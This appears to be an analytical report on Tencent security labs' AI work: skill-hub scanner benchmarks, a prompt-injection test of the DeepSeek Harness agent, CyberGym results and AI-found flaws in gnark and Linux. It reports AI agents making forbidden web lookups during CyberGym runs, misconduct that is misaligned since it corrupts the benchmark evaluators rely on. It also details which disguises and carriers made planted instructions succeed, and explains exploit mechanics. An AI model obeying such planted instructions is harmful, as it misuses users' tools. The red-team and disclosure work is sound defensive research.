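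These scores look better than they would on a real hub, because 70 percent of the test cases are risky. If only 100 of 10,000 skills were risky, the top-ranked setup would catch nearly all of them, but its false-alarm rate of 6.6 percent would also produce about 650 wrong warnings, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini's rate would produce about 120 wrong warnings. For a hub, a low false-alarm rate may therefore matter more than the highest F1 score.

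Zhuque also compared three scanners from other developers, all running on DeepSeek v4 Flash. Skill Vetter, a free skill that guides an agent through an audit, had the highest recall and F1 when it ran in OpenClaw. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 24 percent of safe skills, and NVIDIA's missed more risky skills than the other two.

A.I.G did less well in an outside test. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). Depending on the model, A.I.G caught between 79.8 and 87.5 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 7.3 and 13.6 percent of the benign ones. The best scanner, Skill Vetter with the model Qwen3.6, caught 93.0 percent and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent.

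With DeepSeek v4 Flash, A.I.G had a recall of 79.8 percent in this study and 96.2 percent in Zhuque's. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Zhuque counted suspicious skills as risky while the outside researchers left them out. The outside researchers also had to choose their own cut-off, because A.I.G gives a score but no final verdict. The test material probably matters as well. Yang, Ying and colleagues found only 37 malicious skills in SkillTrustBench that came from real hubs, and only two were left after they removed duplicates across the datasets. Scanners generally did worse on real malicious skills than on ones researchers had made.

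On one set of real skills, A.I.G's F1 was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek. The set was unusually hard because earlier researchers had labelled all 34 of its benign skills as malicious. Even so, the gap is so large that a hub can't judge A.I.G without knowing which model it runs on.

The outside researchers also found that in 324 of the 412 cases where A.I.G missed a skill, it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. The review meant to remove false alarms was also removing correct ones. Better instructions may help, since Skill Vetter's average F1 rose in eight of nine settings when the researchers rewrote its prompts to address such errors, but they did not try this with A.I.G.

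ClawHub runs A.I.G on the skills it lists. A.I.G reported at least one problem of high severity or worse in 28.0 percent of 83,473 listed skills. Nobody has checked how many of those warnings are correct, but users may well stop reading warnings that appear on more than a quarter of skills.

### The DeepSeek Harness test

In August 2026 Zhuque tested what an agent does after reading a malicious instruction, which scanning a skill can't show. The test used DeepSeek Harness, open-source agent-building software that its makers still described as a developer preview. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) reports 14,560 runs with the model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

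In each run the agent had an ordinary job, such as summarising a web page, and the material it read contained an instruction from the attacker. Zhuque placed the instruction in 16 kinds of material, including emails, spreadsheets and skills, and supplied each kind both as plain text and as a real file. There were 35 goals for the attacker and 13 ways of presenting the instruction, one of which was to state it with no disguise. Every combination ran once:

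16 × 2 × 35 × 13 = 14,560

For 32 of the goals, the agent had to misuse a tool, for example by sending an email or running a command. For the other three, it only had to produce a particular piece of text. The tools were simulations that only recorded what the agent tried to do.

A program and a language model each assessed every run. The program checked for fixed signs of a successful attack, such as a tool call with the attacker's chosen details, while the model read the whole record. The program counted 5.6 percent of runs as full successes for the attacker, and the model counted 5.3 percent. The gap was wider for some attack methods. When the attacker had obscured the wording of the instruction, the program counted 13.6 percent of runs as successes and the model about 9 percent.

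The overall rate combines very different results for different goals. Attacks succeeded, by the language model's count, in 35.7 percent of runs that asked only for text and 2.5 percent of those that required an action. The three text goals made up less than 9 percent of the runs but more than half of the successes. The 2.5 percent figure is more relevant to a company worried about what an agent might do with its email account. That rate is still high if the agent reads thousands of documents and attackers can plant instructions in many of them.

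Success rates varied widely with how the instruction was presented. In plain text, an undisguised instruction succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 percent for one disguised as the last step of a task already under way. Instructions in hidden characters never worked as plain text but succeeded in 25.5 percent of runs when the agent read them from a file, by the program's count. Instructions in skills were a risk in both forms, succeeding 14.3 and 16.0 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for web pages. Testing an agent only by pasting text into it would miss some of these risks.

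In another 21.6 percent of runs, the planted instruction reached the model but had no visible effect. Zhuque doesn't report how many of the remaining runs, about 70 percent of the total, were ones where the agent refused and how many were ones where the model never received the instruction. If the model never received it in many of those runs, the success rate among instructions the model read would be higher than 5.6 percent.

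The results cover one model and one early version of the software, and Zhuque also used the test to present a new A.I.G feature due for release the next month. Zhuque ran the agent without additional protections, although DeepSeek Harness can ask a person for approval, confine the agent to a sandbox and veto tool calls. The agent made 641 calls to sensitive tools, and Zhuque did not measure how many these controls would have stopped.

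## Using AI to find software flaws

By 2020, before language models became good at reading code, Keen's researchers were training neural networks to match compiled code, the machine instructions that users receive, with the source code that people write. Keen's tool BinaryAI uses this matching to identify the open-source components inside a compiled program, which can reveal an old component with a known flaw. Xuanwu and Zhuque now use language models for the harder job of finding flaws that nobody has reported.

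### Atuin AI on the CyberGym benchmark

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's fuzzing service found all of them by feeding programs huge numbers of malformed inputs until one caused a failure. At Level 1, the setting for which most developers report results, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. It has to write a proof of concept, an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. An input that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw.

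Level 1 therefore tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw, as the security company depthfirst points out in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Someone has already found, described and fixed the flaw. In a real search, the agent would have no description and no assurance that a flaw existed.

Xuanwu ran Atuin AI on this test with GLM-5.1, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. The lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* describes a manager agent that splits each task into stages and assigns them to subagents with different skills. Suppose a task's description mentions an image reader that crashes when a colour table is damaged. One subagent might work out which values in the file reach the faulty code, while another builds image files and uses a debugger to watch how the program handles them. If a file crashes the program in the wrong place, the manager records the mismatch and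 assigns more work. The agents follow written procedures based on expert practice, and automatic reminders redirect them if they stall or drift towards an unrelated crash.

In July 2026, Xuanwu reported that Atuin AI had solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0 percent. Zhipu had reported 68.7 percent for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a difference of about 230 tasks.

Xuanwu's first CyberGym score was 85.1 percent. After discussions with CyberGym's developers, the lab found that part of the run had used feedback based on the fixed versions of the programs, which do not exist when a flaw is still unknown. Xuanwu replaced this feedback with an internal reviewer that assessed whether each crash matched the description, and the score fell by 1.1 points.

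Internet access was potentially a bigger problem, because information about these old flaws is public. Xuanwu told the agents not to look them up but did not block them from doing so. Other models then reviewed every successful run, and the lab discarded and repeated 127 runs for forbidden lookups, equal to a tenth of the tasks Atuin AI finally solved. Xuanwu's staff also checked 50 runs that the reviewing models had passed and found no more lookups. Even if those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6 percent of the successful runs, or some 75 tasks, could still have involved one. That is too few to explain the gap with Claude Code.

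A second test gives better evidence that web searches weren't responsible for most of the score. For *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, Tencent Xuanwu Lab used the newer GLM-5.2 and allowed connections only to model providers, package registries and internal services. Atuin AI solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, or 84.8 percent. The newer model could have masked a small loss from the stricter rules. The lab ran each task only once, so the 13 extra solved tasks are too few to show that GLM-5.2 made Atuin AI better.

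The harness's share of the 15.3 points is harder to determine. Both tests used the same model, but Zhipu ran one and Xuanwu the other, and Xuanwu does not compare their time limits, tools or costs. An Atuin AI run can include several agents, many candidate proofs of concept and rounds of revision. It may use far more computing than a Claude Code run, and if so, part of the gain would come from doing more work rather than organising it better. Running both harnesses in the same environment on the same budget would settle this. Removing Atuin AI's parts one at a time would then show which matter.

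A better model can also close such a gap. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company's harness scored about 53 percent on CyberGym, when earlier evaluations had reached only about 28 percent. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5 with a reported score of 50 percent. A newer model may have caught up with Atuin AI in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent in August 2026. Atuin AI had achieved almost exactly the same score with Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2.

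By then others had moved ahead. Wang (2026) reported in *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* that Fudan University's Whitzard ranked second in mid-August with 91.2 percent, up from 68.9 percent for an earlier version. Two weeks later the security company TrendAI took first place with 97 percent, nearly four points above the previous leader, according to Gibson (2026) in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*. The best systems scored only about 20 percent when CyberGym appeared in June 2025. depthfirst argues that differences between 90 and 95 percent now mean little, because some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the fix. Atuin AI's 12-point gap from the top is probably too large to dismiss for that reason.

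### The gnark flaw

In August 2025 Xuanwu's automated engine, also called Atuin, found a previously unknown flaw in gnark, a code library for zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let people show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, someone could prove that they hold a valid signature for a payment without showing the signature.

These signatures contain two values, R and S. S should be at least zero and less than a fixed number called the order, but gnark did not check this, according to *CVE-2025-57801 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. The check matters because signature arithmetic starts again from zero whenever it reaches the order.

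Suppose the order is 7 and a valid signature has S = 3. Adding 7 gives 10, a different number with the same remainder after division by 7:

3 mod 7 = 10 mod 7 = 3

Without the range check, gnark accepts either number. Suppose a payment system prevents people from spending the same coin twice by keeping a list of the signatures it has accepted. A customer pays with S = 3, and the system adds that signature to its list. The customer then submits the same payment with S = 10. This signature is valid and isn't on the list, so the system accepts the coin again. Requiring 0 ≤ S < 7 would have ruled out the second signature.

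The attack requires a valid signature to start from and works only against systems that use R and S to recognise repeats. Xuanwu advertised in its headline that a project of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also uses gnark, but that alone does not mean the project was vulnerable.

Gnark's maintainers rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it in version 0.14.0. According to GitHub's *GHSA-95V9-HV42-PWRJ* (2025), their first patch mistakenly still let S equal the order. In the example above, it would have rejected 10 but accepted 7, which is equivalent to 0. The maintainers considered this case unlikely to be exploitable and corrected it after another report.

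The advisory credits Xuanwu's AI team, the Atuin engine and two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Tencent Xuanwu Lab attributes the discovery to Atuin and says it then reproduced the flaw with the university groups. This is good evidence that the engine can find a subtle mistake in specialised code, but it doesn't show how many false leads the engine produced or how much work people did to confirm this flaw.

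### Blue Team Bot and Corvus AI

Zhuque says it began developing Blue Team Bot in 2023 and that by April 2026 the bot had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high-risk. Eighteen of the 33 were in the OpenClaw agent. Others were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

Some of these flaws arise from the way AI products work. Langflow's assistant had a model write Python code, then ran the code to check it, so a logged-in user who could influence what the model wrote could run commands on the server. A flaw in OpenClaw came from a more familiar oversight. The developers had blocked one way for a permitted tool to read the server's settings, which can include passwords and keys, but had missed another.

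Zhuque also tested the bot on the XBOW benchmark, where it completed 102 of 104 hacking exercises. The lab says this beat the most popular open-source AI tool for such attacks. But each exercise contains a planted flaw, so the score is weak evidence of how the bot would handle a system that might have none. The flaws in OpenClaw and Linux are better evidence, because the bot had to find them in software that people use.

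In July and August 2026 the lab reported two older and more serious Linux flaws. It used Corvus AI in its work on both. Corvus AI is a system of several agents that can search code, build test versions of Linux and examine crashes. It saves its evidence, including failed attempts, so work can continue across tasks and models.

The first flaw had been in Linux for 18 years, in the code for SCTP, a protocol for sending data over a network. It let a user with few privileges take full control of a computer. Corvus AI's part in the discovery is unclear. In the public advisory, *CVE-2026-64564*, Zhang (2026) credits it with helping to analyse the code, reproduce the flaw, develop the attack and test it on several systems. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026) says the search began with a research plan for which parts of SCTP to examine. Corvus AI split the plan into smaller tasks, but Zhuque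 does not say who wrote the plan.

Tencent Zhuque Lab credits Corvus AI itself with discovering the second flaw, Vghost. It affected vhost, a part of Linux that speeds up data transfers for virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one). The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) traces the flaw to two changes, each reasonable by itself. In 2017 developers added a shortcut that avoided rechecking memory addresses. In 2020 they moved another check to a later step, where the shortcut could bypass it. A person reviewing either change could easily have missed the problem because it appeared only when the two worked together.

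Zhuque demonstrated the attack on five versions of Linux from different suppliers. Any local user could carry it out on four of them, but on Ubuntu the user had to belong to a particular group. In one configuration, the attack also worked from inside a virtual machine against the computer hosting it. The fix came out on August 3 and the full account on October 12, when there was no public sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

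### What the counts leave out

The 33 zero-days are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because Tencent Zhuque Lab reported them to developers outside Tencent, who could confirm and fix the real flaws and reject the rest. The lab says in one place that the developers confirmed all 33, but in another only that all had entered disclosure or repair.

The count is still hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Finding 33 real flaws among 40 candidates would be remarkable, but if the bot had produced 4,000, experts would have spent a great deal of time rejecting the rest. If finders don't do that work, maintainers may have to. Zhuque notes that the developers of the widely used tool cURL closed their bounty programme and that HackerOne suspended one of its own as reports arrived faster than people could handle them. depthfirst proposes measuring false alarms per confirmed flaw,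 but neither Zhuque nor Xuanwu has published that figure.

Zhuque also leaves out what the search cost and how many hours its staff spent on it. The 18 OpenClaw flaws came from repeatedly probing the same type of protection, so they are not 18 independent successes. This is a sensible way to search, since a developer who makes a mistake once may well have made it elsewhere. But a tool could look productive because it had found one badly designed component.

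### Expert judgement and harnesses

Zhuque argues that discovered flaws are becoming common and that expert judgement and good harnesses are now the scarce resources. An expert chooses targets that matter, uses one flaw to find related ones and checks that a report is correct before sending it. The lab picked OpenClaw, for example, because many companies had already connected it to their systems. To show why harnesses matter, Zhuque cites Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6, which almost never developed a working attack alone but succeeded against the FreeBSD operating system in a harness that people guided.

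The case for judgement is persuasive because a company with thousands of possible flaws has to decide which to fix first, and an AI that finds more of them makes that decision harder. According to Zhuque, even Anthropic had professionals check its strongest model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89 percent of 198 cases, which suggests that people may eventually be able to check fewer reports.

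Harnesses may not stay scarce for long. The CyberGym results suggest that a good harness can bring an older model roughly level with its successors, but that advantage could disappear with the next model release. Zhuque instead expects each better model to make its harness more valuable. Atuin AI's gain of 0.8 points with GLM-5.2 gives little support for this, though Atuin AI had less room to improve because it already scored 84 percent on the benchmark.

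### Defence and attack

Zhuque's team identified the SCTP flaw on July 12, 2026 and reported it to the Linux developers the same day. By July 15 the team had a reliable attack that gave full control of a computer. The fix entered Linux's networking code nine days later. An attacker with a similar tool could have found the flaw first and exploited it before the fix, and anyone slow to update would have remained exposed for longer.

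Xuanwu was one of several security firms and universities that worked with Zhipu before the launch of GLM-5.3 to test the model, which makes such work more widely available. The trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, ChinaTechNews reported. More than 1,000 were of medium to high risk. ChinaTechNews did not break down the total by partner, so Xuanwu's share is unknown.

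GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it beyond its maker's control. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it as the strongest open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, roughly level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Zhuque had cited a similar lag of six months in April. Testing the model before release gave defenders a chance to fix some flaws first, but attackers can now use it to search for flaws in software that the trials did not cover.

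Tencent took a more cautious approach with Hy4, the open model it released on November 4, 2026. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company removed training data on developing attacks, reverse engineering (working out how software works without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission). The remaining cybersecurity data was meant to be defensive. Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, from August, lists security experts among the staff who helped build the training data, which is compatible with Reuters' account because security experts can also supply defensive material.

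The filtering also hinders defenders, who use reverse engineering and penetration testing too, so Hy4 would probably be a poor choice for Blue Team Bot. It is uncertain how well the limits will hold, because users can train an open model further or give it the missing knowledge through a harness. Testing Hy4 with and without these additions would show how much protection the filtering provides.

Chinese law also affects who learns of a flaw before there is a fix. The Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 1, 2021, require makers in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The provisions encourage but do not require finders to notify the maker and the state's vulnerability databases. Zhipu sent the flaws from the GLM-5.3 trials to two of these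 databases, CNVD and CNNVD.

Finders face stricter rules on publication. They generally have to wait until the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. Xuanwu could therefore report the flaw in gnark directly to its foreign developers. Zhuque's position with Linux may be more complicated, because Tencent distributes its own version of Linux and could have a maker's duty to report within two days.

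Because of the deadline, the Chinese government learns of many flaws while users are still exposed to them. Officials could use this knowledge to warn people at risk or to mount attacks, and they will learn of more flaws as AI finds more.
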